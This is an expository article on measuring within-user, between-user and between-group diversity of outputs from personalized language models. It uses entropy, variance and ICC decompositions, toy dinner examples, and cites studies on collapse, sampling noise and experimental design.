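# Measuring between-group and within-group output diversity in personalized language models

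## Variety across users and variety for one user

A personalized language model adapts its answers to the person using it. It may receive a short profile of that person with each question, notes that software extracted from earlier conversations, or a set of numbers fitted to the person's past writing during training. Its answers can vary between users, and they can also vary when one user repeats the same request. These properties are separate, so a model whose answers differ greatly between users may still give each user the same answer whenever that user repeats a request. A measurement that samples only one answer per user would miss this.

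Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each ask for a dinner idea. Ana is a vegetarian who likes spicy food, and Ben grills meat most evenings. Each sends the request four times, each time in a new conversation, so the model has no earlier answers to avoid repeating. Four imaginary models might respond as follows.

| Model | Ana's four answers | Ben's four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for each user and different between users | lentil curry, chilli tofu, chickpea stew, bean tacos | ribs, lamb skewers, steak, pork chops |
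| Varied, but with no regard to the user | steak, lentil curry, pizza, fish soup | pizza, fish soup, steak, lentil curry |
| One fixed answer per user | lentil curry, four times | ribs, four times |
| One fixed answer for everyone | pizza, four times | pizza, four times |

Within-user diversity is the variety among repeated answers to the same prompt for the same user. Between-user diversity is how much answer distributions differ between users on the same prompt. A model that offers Ana four vegetarian dishes and Ben four kinds of grilled meat has both. A model that draws from the same menu for both users has only within-user diversity. Ana and Ben see the dishes in a different order, but over many repetitions their lists would match.

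Answers can collapse within users, when each user's answers shrink to one or a few, or across users, when different users get the same answers. If Ana always gets curry and Ben always gets ribs, answers have collapsed within users. If everyone always gets pizza, they have collapsed in both ways. The common menu is collapse across users, since Ana and Ben have the same odds of getting each dish.

A researcher who asked each model once for Ana and once for Ben would probably record two different dishes from every model except the one that always suggests pizza. Adding more users would not help tell those other models apart. If a model gives each of a thousand users one fixed dish, its total diversity (the variety in all answers pooled over users and samples) could still include hundreds of dishes.

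Current systems sometimes give fixed answers of this sort. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 open-ended questions with conversation histories built from real chats, and had six models answer each question ten times. Two answers counted as the same if seeing one after the other would add little for the user. With no user information, about 6% of the questions got the same answer all ten times. With memory software, which stores material from past conversations and passes the relevant parts to the model, the share averaged about 34%. When the models instead received the whole history, the share was only 9.5%, so a model can have access to a user's past and still vary its answers. Each question came with only one history, so the experiment measures within-user diversity but not how much answers differ between users.

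### The user-conditioned policy and how developers build it

A language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Machine-learning researchers call a rule that assigns such probabilities a policy. A user-conditioned policy, written π(y | x, u), is the probability distribution over answers y that a model gives for a prompt x and information u about a particular user. Ana's policy might give four dishes a probability of one quarter each, or it might give lentil curry a probability of one, in which case she would get lentil curry every time. Within-user diversity is the variety within one user's distribution, while between-user diversity is how much several users' distributions differ on the same prompt.

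*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the aim of personalization through a reward r(x, y, u), which measures how well answer y to prompt x suits user u. The best policy for a user is the one with the highest expected reward. This definition does not require variety, so a policy that always returns Ana's top-scoring dish satisfies it.

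The reward usually comes from people's comparisons of answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A pretrained model first learns to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give the preferred answer a higher numerical score. For summaries of Reddit posts, the training data contained about 64,000 such comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

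An ordinary reward model does not take the user as an input. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives the example of annotators of whom 60% like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Training on their averaged preferences favors direct answers, even for users who prefer caveats. This is one way outputs can collapse across users, and Gârbacea argues for preventing it by giving the model information about the user.

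Developers can personalize a model without changing its weights by putting user information in the prompt, either as a written profile or as past messages that a search tool selects for the question. They can also train a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one user and is adjusted during training so that the model better predicts that user's text or choices. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores about 32,000 numbers per user and places them before the question. A rival design that gives each user a separate set of extra weights needs about 4.2 million. Cao and colleagues scored their system on accuracy, rating error and overlap with reference texts. They left output diversity to future work, noting that a personalized model "should not collapse to one narrow pattern" when a user may have several plausible preferences.

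User information can also enter through the reward model. Some developers train several reward models for different users, and others train one that receives a description of the user along with the prompt and answer. The reward model must be able to use that description. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding a user profile to the input of general reward models made them perform worse than with no profile, because they had been trained on prompts and answers alone.

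Training on many users' preferences also does not guarantee that the users get different answers. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, describes how joint training can suppress less common preferences, so that different users receive increasingly similar responses.

### Groups, people and repeated answers

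A single user rarely gives enough feedback for a model to learn from, so, as Xie and colleagues note, developers often use feedback from other users with similar preferences. Many evaluations also group people by age, country or political views. This gives three nested levels: a group, the people in it, and the repeated answers for each person. For the dinner request, the group might be vegetarians, the people might be Ana, Chloe and Dev, and the repeated answers would be those each person gets by making the request several times.

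The phrase "within-group variety" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the variety is across users or for one user. Suppose a model always suggests lentil curry to Ana, mushroom risotto to Chloe and bean tacos to Dev, who are all vegetarians. The group receives three different dishes, but each user always receives the same one. A researcher might instead write one profile, "a vegetarian", and sample three answers for it, which measures how much the model varies for a single input. Someone could report both results as within-group variety, but this model would score high on the first measure and zero on the second.

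Here, within-group diversity means variety among the answers for different people who share a group or profile, and within-user diversity means variety among repeated answers for one person. Between-group diversity is how much answers to the same prompt differ between groups. If the model learns only that Ana and Chloe are vegetarians, it receives the same input for both when they send the same prompt, so any difference between their answers comes from random sampling.

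### One input, many inputs and many users

Researchers separated two kinds of variety well before they studied personalization. Kirk and colleagues defined per-input diversity as the variety among several outputs for the same input, averaged over inputs. They defined across-input diversity as the variety in a set with one output from each input. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts, then measured per-input diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they pooled the first summary of every post and scored that set.

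Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity on measures of wording and meaning, but across-input diversity fell only a little. Looking only across inputs would therefore have missed most of the loss. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference either way. These results come from short summaries written by a model with 7 billion parameters. In early trials on general instructions, with longer outputs, Kirk and colleagues saw no clear effect.

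Many studies measure diversity only across inputs, sometimes for good reason. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) generated one output per input because they wanted to compare the general range of vocabulary, grammar and meaning in model text with that in human text. They were not studying how repeated answers to one question vary.

Users are a third source of variation, alongside prompts and repetitions. If we treat the user information as part of the input, "dinner idea, for Ana" and "dinner idea, for Ben" are two inputs, and per-input diversity becomes within-user diversity. But across-input diversity then rises both when Ana and Ben get different dinner ideas and when Ana asks about dinner and then about photosynthesis, which has nothing to do with personalization. To isolate between-user diversity, a researcher has to keep the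 prompt fixed and change only the user. A researcher can also change only the prompt, or repeat the same prompt for the same user.

*Guiding Variational Response Generator to Exploit Persona* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed Users-Distinct, an early measure that holds the prompt fixed. It takes one generated reply to the same query for each of several users and computes the share of distinct words and distinct two-word sequences in the whole set. Because it uses only one reply per user, a model that always gives a user the same reply can get the same score as a model that has a dozen different replies for each user.

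Randomness in a model also raises the score. On conversations from the Chinese social network Douban, a model with a random component and no user information scored 0.367 for words and 0.467 for word pairs. The same type of model with user information scored only slightly higher, at 0.377 and 0.486. A model with user information but no random component scored only 0.183 and 0.199, although its replies were closer to the users' own language. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to randomness. On film dialogue, the random model without user information ranked lower, so the size of the problem depends on the data.

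Wu and colleagues' system had the highest Users-Distinct scores on Douban, 0.406 and 0.524. Its training also included a term that narrows the range of replies when the user is known, because they reasoned that one person's replies to a query should resemble each other more than an unknown speaker's. Wu and colleagues thus wanted more variety between users and less for each user. They nevertheless call what Users-Distinct measures "in-group diversity", where the group is the set of users.

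### When a user wants alternatives

If Ana has no lentils in the house, she will ask again, and a model with one fixed answer per user will suggest lentil curry again. The model would have offered Ben ribs, but that doesn't help Ana, because she never sees his answers. Like any individual user, she sees only within-user diversity. Between-user diversity matters to someone who looks at the whole population, such as a researcher worried that millions of people are getting the same advice.

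Personalization can increase variety across users while reducing variety for each user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a user profile or retrieved memories lowered the recall of useful options in every model tested, and that the missing options differed between subpopulations. If Ana's answers lose the grilled dishes and Ben's lose the curries, their answers become less alike, but both users have fewer options.

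Sometimes a user wants the same answer every time. Two plus two should always be four, and a warning about a dangerous dose should not depend on chance. Dhingra (2026) goes further in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, arguing that in open-ended dialogue variety is desirable across users, while each user's answers should stay consistent with their established preferences. This is right, but answers can be consistent with a preference without being identical. Ana wants every suggestion to be meat-free, and four different vegetarian dishes meet that requirement as well as the same dish four times. Gârbacea points out that the same person may want one kind of response when casually exploring and another when making a critical decision. A model that cannot tell which applies has some reason not to settle on a single answer.

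How much variety people would choose is less certain. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a field study of a recommendation system, users clicked somewhat more with standard personalized ranking than with a more diverse ranking (65.37% versus 62.07%), but they valued being able to switch to the diverse one. A recommendation feed shows many items at once, so users still have a choice under the standard ranking, which they don't have when a chatbot repeats the same answer.

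Chatbot users do not always welcome more personalization. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that annotators preferred replies that drew on memory in 43.3% of comparisons when the model was prompted to personalize cautiously, and in 34.6% when it was prompted to personalize aggressively. Those judgments concern single replies, so they are evidence about how much a model should use information about a user, and only indirectly about variety.

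One way around the uncertainty is to let the user decide. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of variety in model outputs, recommends work on models that can adjust between diversity and consistency to suit the task and the user's expectations. An experiment in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) shows what such a control could look like. The researchers taught a model a new word meaning "diverse". Adding that word to a prompt made the model's repeated answers varied enough that it found the right number much more often in a guessing game.

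## Splitting total variety into its parts

When a model's answers are numbers, the simplest measure of variety is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four people each ask a model twice how many minutes a day they should exercise. Ana and Chloe are beginners, while Ben and Finn run regularly.

| Group | Person | Two answers | Person's average | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
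| Beginners | Ana | 20, 24 | 22 | 27 |
| Beginners | Chloe | 30, 34 | 32 | 27 |
| Runners | Ben | 40, 44 | 42 | 47 |
| Runners | Finn | 50, 54 | 52 | 47 |

The average of all eight answers is 37. Each group's average is 10 minutes away from that, each person's average is 5 minutes away from the group's, and each answer is 2 minutes away from the person's. Squaring these distances gives 100, 25 and 4. They add up to 129, which is also the variance of the eight answers taken together. In general:

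total variance = variance between groups + variance between people in a group + variance between repeated answers for a person

With only one answer per person, the last two parts cannot be separated, because there is no second answer to compare with the first.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people, including differences between their groups. Here it is 125/129, or 0.97. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, applies the same idea to personas, which are written descriptions of the people a model answers as. It treats each answer as the sum of an overall average for the question, a stable shift for the persona, and a remainder that varies between calls to the model. An ICC of 1 means that a persona gives the same answer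 on every call.

Researchers have to estimate the ICC from a few answers per persona, and averages of a few answers differ somewhat by chance. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which examines how much personas change a model's output, uses a standard formula that corrects for this:

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

Here k is the number of answers per persona. MS_within is the variance of answers around their own persona's average, and MS_between is k times the variance of those averages. If personas made no difference, the two would be about equal and the ICC would be near 0. For the exercise answers, MS_within is 8 and MS_between is 333, which gives an ICC of 0.95. This is slightly below 0.97 because the formula treats the four people and their answers as a sample from a larger population.

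*The Chameleon's Limit* sampled each persona three times and computed the ICC for seven linguistic features. The average ICC ranged from 0.505 for Qwen3-4B to 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, so personas explained about half of the variation in the first model and a sixth in the second. The paper calls the rest noise, which is fair if the aim is to imitate distinct people. But the same variation is also within-user diversity, and some of it might be useful to a person who asks the same question again.

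Other studies report much higher shares. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters who showed a trait at different intensities. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores, and differences between repeated conversations accounted for 6.8%. The between-persona share is large because the personas were designed to differ in intensity. More similar personas would give a lower share even if the model varied just as much from one conversation to the next.

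Real people's writing has a far lower ICC. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored people's online posts on 26 psychological dimensions and found that only 26–28% of the variance came from stable differences between people. Each person's posts came from different situations, so the within-person part includes changes of context as well as the variation that would remain if someone answered the same question twice. The 26–28% figure is therefore not a target for a model's repeated answers.

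The ICC also cannot show whether a model has collapsed. If the model in the exercise example always gave each person the average of its current answers to them, the ICC would rise to 1, even though the advice would differ no more between people than before. The ICC would also be 1 if the model always told the beginners 36 minutes and the runners 37. The size of each part therefore matters as well as the share. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports both parts as multiples of the variance among matched human answers, along with how often a persona gave the same answer in all three repetitions.

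### Entropy and the effective number of answers

Dinner ideas such as lentil curry and ribs can't be averaged, so their variety needs a measure designed for categories. Shannon entropy works on categories because it uses only the probability p of each answer. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all answers, measured in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain, 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are.

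Let Y be the answer, x the prompt and U a user picked at random. The total entropy splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; U | x) + H(Y | U, x)

The left side is the entropy of all users' pooled answers. The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of the users' own answer distributions, so it measures within-user diversity. It is zero only if every user always gets one fixed answer.

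The middle term, the mutual information between user and answer, measures between-user diversity. It is how much, on average, learning who the user is reduces uncertainty about the answer. *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity* (Marcon, Scotti and colleagues, 2014) describes the corresponding quantity in ecology as the information gained from knowing what each community contains. If Ana and Ben have the same odds of getting every dish, knowing the user does not help predict the dish, so the mutual information is zero.

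All three terms refer to a single prompt. A researcher with many prompts can compute them for each prompt and then average.

Bits are hard to picture, so ecologists convert entropy to an effective number, the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. With entropy in bits, the conversion is 2 raised to that power, so 2 bits become four effective answers. Adding entropies then becomes multiplying effective numbers:

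gamma = alpha × beta

In ecology, gamma is the diversity of a whole region, alpha is the average diversity of the places within it, and beta is the variation between those places. For a personalized model, users correspond to places and answers to species. Gamma is then total diversity, alpha is within-user diversity, and beta is between-user diversity.

### Two users and four dishes

Suppose Ana and Ben ask for a dinner idea equally often, and the model knows four dishes.

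| Model | Ana gets | Ben gets | Total (gamma) | Within users (alpha) | Between users (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | curry or tofu, equally likely | ribs or steak, equally likely | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Collapsed | always curry | always ribs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the user | any of the four, equally likely | any of the four, equally likely | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the healthy model, each dish makes up a quarter of the pooled answers, so the total entropy is 2 bits, or four effective dishes. Each user's answers have an entropy of 1 bit, or two effective dishes. The remaining bit is the mutual information, which gives a beta of 2. In the collapsed model, each user's entropy is zero, so the total of 1 bit is all between users. In the model that ignores the user, each user's distribution matches the pooled one, so the between-user part is zero.

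Total diversity is the same for the healthy model and the one that ignores the user (4), and between-user diversity is the same for the healthy model and the collapsed one (2). Alpha differs across all three, but it is highest for the model that ignores the user, which offers Ana, a vegetarian, ribs or steak half the time. None of these measures reflects whether an answer suits the user who gets it.

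### Reading alpha and beta

*Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) shows that alpha is the geometric mean of the users' effective numbers, so it can hide differences between users. If Ana always gets the same dish and Ben gets four dishes equally often, alpha is 2, the same as if each of them got two dishes equally often. A researcher looking for collapse within users should also report how many users have an effective number near 1.

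An effective number also gives little weight to rare answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about time. The 617 responses that offered a single metaphor compared time to 11 different things, but 85.1% of them compared it to a river, so the effective number was only 1.86. Two equally common metaphors would give almost the same value, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer too.

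Beta ranges from 1, when all users have the same distribution, to the number of users, when they ask equally often and no two share an answer. Leinster also defines redundancy, the effective number of users across whom a typical answer is spread. For equally weighted users, redundancy is the number of users divided by beta, so if a thousand users have a beta of 4, a typical answer is spread across an effective 250 users.

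Alpha, beta and gamma also stay the same when one user is split into two identical users whose weights add up to the original user's weight. If the model treats Ana's work and home accounts exactly alike, a researcher can count them as one user or split her weight between two and get the same values.

Groups add another factor. Ecologists already split diversity over several nested scales. *Scale-Dependence of Processes Structuring Dung Beetle Metacommunities*, for example, separates differences between sampling sites, between areas, and between an island and the mainland. That study adds up average numbers of species, but entropy splits the same way:

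H(Y | x) = I(Y; G | x) + I(Y; U | G, x) + H(Y | U, x)

G is the user's group. The new middle term measures how much it helps to know the person as well as the group. Suppose Ana and Chloe are vegetarians, Ben and Finn eat meat, and each gets two dishes that nobody else gets. The total is 8, the product of 2 for groups, 2 for people within a group and 2 for repeated answers to the same person. If the model were given only each user's group, Ana and Chloe would share four dishes, and Ben and Finn would share the other four. The total would still be 8, but the factors would be 2, 1 and 4.

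### Why a share of the total misleads

The share of total entropy that lies between users can mislead as a summary of personalization, because it can rise without users' answers becoming more different from each other. In the healthy model this share is 50%, because 1 of the 2 bits is between users. In the collapsed model it is 100%. Ana's answers were already completely different from Ben's before the collapse, and the share doubled only because each of them lost a dish.

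A partial collapse has the same effect. If each user gets a favorite dish 90% of the time and the other dish 10% of the time, within-user entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The between-user share rises to 68%, while the effective number of dishes per user falls from 2 to about 1.4. The ICC has the same weakness, since it and the between-user share both have within-user variation in the denominator.

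Reporting beta itself avoids this problem when users' answers never overlap, but when they overlap, collapse can raise beta too. Suppose Ana gets curry 40% of the time and each of the other three dishes 20% of the time, while Ben gets ribs 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. They get nearly the same mix of dishes, so beta is only 1.03, and alpha is 3.8. If further training makes the model always choose each user's most likely dish, Ana always gets curry and Ben always gets ribs. Beta rises to 2 and alpha falls to 1. The two users' answers now differ more from each other, but the model has learned nothing new about either user. A rise in beta is therefore hard to interpret without alpha.

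Alpha and beta still measure different things. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, argued that the value of one should not restrict the possible values of the other, since otherwise nobody could fairly compare beta between regions with different alphas. Leinster proves that the entropy-based versions meet this condition. In the proof, every user has the same effective number of outputs, and no two users share an output. Alpha is then that number, which can be anything from 1 upward. Beta is the effective number of users, which can be anything from 1 to the actual number, depending on how often each user asks. Every combination is therefore possible, even though modifying a model may change both.

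### Rao's quadratic entropy for free text

Computing entropy requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Such a rule is easy to set for a multiple-choice question and harder for paragraphs. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, and they note that the effective number depends on how fine the labels are. For example, a coarser scheme would merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river".

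Rao's quadratic entropy measures how much two randomly drawn answers differ on average, so it doesn't need labels. For text, researchers usually use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Schaeffer and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 and define dissimilarity as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. With these choices, Rao's measure equals the total variance of the embeddings, so it can be split into the average variance within users plus the variance between users' average embeddings. The split is exact if each user contributes the same number of answers.

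The dinner example shows a drawback of this addition. If any two different dishes have a dissimilarity of 1, Rao's measure is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index.

| Model | Total | Within users | Between users, by subtraction | Between users, rescaled averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Collapsed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
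| Ignores the user | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

When computed by subtraction, the between-user part is twice as large for the collapsed model as for the healthy one, even though Ana and Ben share no dishes in either case. This happens because averaging a user's varied answers pulls the average embedding toward the center, and so closer to other users' averages. The last column shows the between-user part after rescaling each user's average embedding to length 1, as Schaeffer and colleagues do in their figures. The healthy and collapsed models then get the same between-user value, but the parts no longer add up to the total.

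Effective numbers also avoid this problem. *Phylogenetic beta diversity, similarity, and differentiation measures based on Hill numbers*, a paper on diversity measures that account for evolutionary history, explains that measures of the Gini–Simpson type do not split into independent parts by addition, but the matching effective numbers do by multiplication. For the Gini–Simpson index, the effective number is 1 divided by (1 minus the index). The healthy model's total of 0.75 becomes 4 and its within-user value of 0.50 becomes 2, so beta, the ratio of the two, is 2. The collapsed model has a total of 2, a within-user value of 1 and a beta of 2, as it did with Shannon entropy. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* extends the approach to species that differ by degrees, again taking beta as the ratio of gamma to alpha.

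Schaeffer and colleagues applied Rao's measure to 15 language models instead of users. Each model wrote 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. The average within-model value was 0.191 and the total was 0.341, so the between-model value was 0.150 by subtraction. Using rescaled averages instead gave a between-model value of 0.184.

These values look small partly because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a style. In a separate set of responses, pairs that expressed different ideas still had a median cosine similarity of about 0.7. Embedding measures can also change without a clear change in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the total rose from 0.341 to 0.443, but the effective number of ideas, counted from labels, did not increase significantly (3.34 to 3.99). If personalization changes Rao's measure, some of the change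 may therefore be in tone or wording.

### The Conditional Vendi Score

The Vendi Score gives an effective number of distinct answers without requiring labels. A researcher compares every answer with every other, puts the similarities in a square table with 1s on the diagonal, and divides the table by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues describe how its content spreads over independent directions. They are positive or zero and add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1 when all the answers are identical to n when all n answers are completely dissimilar.

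In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026) try to separate variety that comes from different prompts from variety that comes from the model. They build a table of similarities between the prompts and multiply it, entry by entry, with the table of similarities between the outputs. They then subtract the entropy of the prompt table from the entropy of this combined table, and the conditional score is the exponential of the difference. The ordinary Vendi Score equals the conditional score times a second factor for the information that prompts and outputs share, so the split has the same form as gamma = alpha × beta.

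Jalali and colleagues generated pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. When they prompted only for "an animal", both the ordinary and the conditional scores rose as the number of kinds grew. When they named the animal in the prompts, the ordinary score still rose, but the conditional score barely did. They also had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls randomness. The conditional score rose from 45.4 at the lowest temperature to 49.6 at the highest.

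To study personalization, a researcher can hold the prompt fixed and build the second table from user information. If its entries are 1 for the same user and 0 for different users, and different dishes count as completely dissimilar, the conditional scores for the three dinner models are 2, 1 and 4, the same as their alphas.

Partial similarity between users makes the result harder to interpret. Jalali and colleagues' score compares outputs across similar prompts, so it does not need repeated outputs for each prompt. They prove that when prompts form tight, well-separated clusters, a version of the score is close to the geometric mean of the clusters' own Vendi Scores. If Ana and Chloe have nearly identical profiles, they will count as one cluster. If Ana always gets curry and Chloe always gets risotto, the score, which measures within-group diversity, will be about 2 even though each woman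 gets only one dish. Treating every user as completely different does not help if there is only one answer per user, since the score is then 1 for any model.

The score also depends on the quality of the embeddings and can require many samples. In tests with image captions, the full version had not converged after 25,000 samples, while a version that keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues converged before 15,000.

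### A within-class score that rewards sameness

Researchers in image generation split a score in a similar way several years earlier, but the within-class part had a different purpose. The Inception Score, a common measure of generated images, uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each image shows a dog, a ship and so on. The score is high when the classifier is confident about individual images and the images together cover many classes.

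*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Inception Score to generators that are given a class to produce. Its between-class score measures how much the classifier's average output differs between requested classes. Its within-class score measures how much the classifier's output differs among images generated for the same class. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary Inception Score.

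Splitting the score made it possible to see a failure that the total did not show. On CIFAR10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the generators ACGAN and SGAN had similar Inception Scores of 7.01 and 6.84. ACGAN's between-class score was 6.36 and its within-class score was 1.10, while SGAN's were 2.71 and 2.52. SGAN made varied images, but often of the wrong class. Twenty human raters gave the two generators similar marks for diversity (7.4 and 7.2 out of 10) but very different marks for matching the class (8.0 and 2.5).

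Benny and colleagues want the within-class score to be as low as possible. If someone asks for dogs, variation in the classifier's output means that some images look like cats or horses, or are hard to recognize. Variation in breed or pose has little effect as long as the classifier remains confident that each image shows a dog. A generator that produced the same clear picture of a dog every time would get the best possible within-class score for that class, which is 1. ACGAN scored 1.10, slightly better than the 1.14 for real photos. The score therefore measures consistency with the request. Benny and colleagues state that neither the original Inception Score nor their versions can detect mode collapse, the term in image generation for outputs shrinking to a few examples.

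The same applies to personalized text. A classifier that labels Ana's dinners only as vegetarian or not can check whether they fit her diet, but a researcher would also need to label the dishes themselves to see whether she gets different ones.

Benny and colleagues detected collapse within a class using a different measure, which compares the average and spread of generated image features in each class with those of real images from that class. When they simulated collapse by repeatedly shrinking the pool of available images, this measure responded more strongly than the version that compares only class averages. A counterpart for personalized text would need several answers that each user finds acceptable, to show how much that user's answers ought to vary.

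## What a valid measurement must sample and compare

A researcher needs a crossed design to separate variety between users from variety among the answers one user receives. This design pairs every user with every prompt and samples several answers for each pair. With 100 users, 20 prompts and five answers per pair, that makes 10,000 answers.

A valid measurement uses the same prompts for every user, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for differences between users. It needs several prompts because a model may tailor its dinner ideas to each user and still give everyone the same exercise plan. It also needs several answers for each pair of user and prompt, because a single answer can't show whether the model would give it again.

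People who compare models or prompts have the same difficulty. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One complained that a single output from one model could also have come from another.

The repeated answers should come from new conversations and use the settings that users get. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this produces a single output even when the model's probabilities favor no answer strongly. A test at this setting would therefore show collapse within users in almost any model.

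For many evaluations, repeating the same prompt is a poor use of money. Messing splits the error in an average score by source, including the test items, the wording of the prompt and the repeated calls to the model. With N items, V wordings and R repeats, the noise from repeated calls is divided by N × V × R, so it is usually small even when R is 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that spent the same budget on more questions and wordings. This advice applies to average scores, but measuring how much a model's answers to one user vary requires repeating the prompt for that user, and adding users or prompts does not replace those repeats.

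### Correcting for sampling noise

Suppose a model ignores the user entirely, and some numerical feature of its answers has a sampling variance of 1. If a researcher takes one answer from each of many users, the answers will vary across users with a variance of 1, although the users do not differ at all. If the researcher averages five answers per user, the averages will still vary by 1/5, or 0.2. In general, with k answers per user:

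variance of users' averages = true variance between users + sampling variance / k

The correction is to estimate the sampling variance from each user's repeated answers, divide it by k and subtract the result from the variance of the users' averages. If the averages of five answers have a variance of 0.5 and the sampling variance is 1, the true variance between users is about 0.3. The ICC formula in the previous section makes the same subtraction. When users barely differ, the corrected value can be slightly negative by chance. Replacing negative values with zero would make the average over prompts too high, so it is better to keep them.

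Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, sampling noise, the variation among repeated answers to the same question, was usually greater than the noise from the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 2–4 points. Comparing users on the same prompts reduces noise in the same way.

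Effective numbers need a different correction. The model that ignores the user and draws from four equally likely dishes has a true alpha of 4 and a true beta of 1. With only one answer each for Ana and Ben, the estimated alpha is always 1, and the estimated beta is 2 whenever their dishes differ, which happens three times out of four. In those cases, the estimates match the values for the collapsed model that always gives Ana curry and Ben ribs.

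A researcher who has several answers per user can shuffle the user labels among the answers to a prompt and recompute beta many times. The shuffled values show how large beta gets by chance, and only the amount by which the observed beta exceeds them is evidence that users differ. This test needs more than one answer per user, because otherwise shuffling leaves beta unchanged.

Noise can make the benefit of personalization look concentrated in a few users. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested a model that predicts how a user would categorize a news article, given six articles from that user's history. For each of 323 users, they measured how much more accurate the model was with the user's own history than with a random user's. The top tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that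 runs from 0 to 1, was 0.761. But with data shuffled so that every user had the same underlying effect, the coefficient was still 0.758. Each user had only about five test articles, and the noise from such small samples was enough to produce nearly all of the apparent inequality.

The number of repeats needed depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. If two dishes are equally likely for Ana, five answers will all match only about 6% of the time. If one dish has a probability of 90%, five answers will all be that dish 59% of the time, and ten will be 35% of the time. Five identical answers are therefore good evidence against an even split, but weak evidence that Ana can never get anything else.

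### Controls for the effect of user information

An accurate measurement of within-user diversity doesn't show why that diversity is high or low. If the model nearly always suggests lentil curry to Ana, the cause may be the content of her profile, the presence of any profile at all, or earlier training that left the model with few dinner ideas for anyone.

Sampling the same prompts with no user information shows how varied the answers are without personalization. If those answers are just as repetitive as the personalized ones, the profile did not cause the repetition. The *MemBubble* experiment included this control, without which the researchers could not have known that memory software made the answers more repetitive.

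Removing a user's information is a less informative test of personalization if the model learned to depend on that information during training. Romanova and colleagues' model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate with a user's history than with the history hidden, but only 2.3 points more accurate than a separate model trained without histories. The first comparison exaggerated the benefit of personalization because hiding the history made the model worse than one that never had it. A diversity test could go wrong in the same way, since a model missing an input it was trained to use may give unusually varied or uniform answers.

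Giving the model another user's profile tests whether the profile's content matters. If Ana's dinner ideas are as repetitive with Ben's profile as with her own, having a profile may narrow the answers whatever it contains. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports a related test of how evaluators judge answers. Evaluators who did not see a user's profile preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5% of comparisons, and this fell to 54.8% when they saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, but the rest remained even though the profile no longer matched the user.

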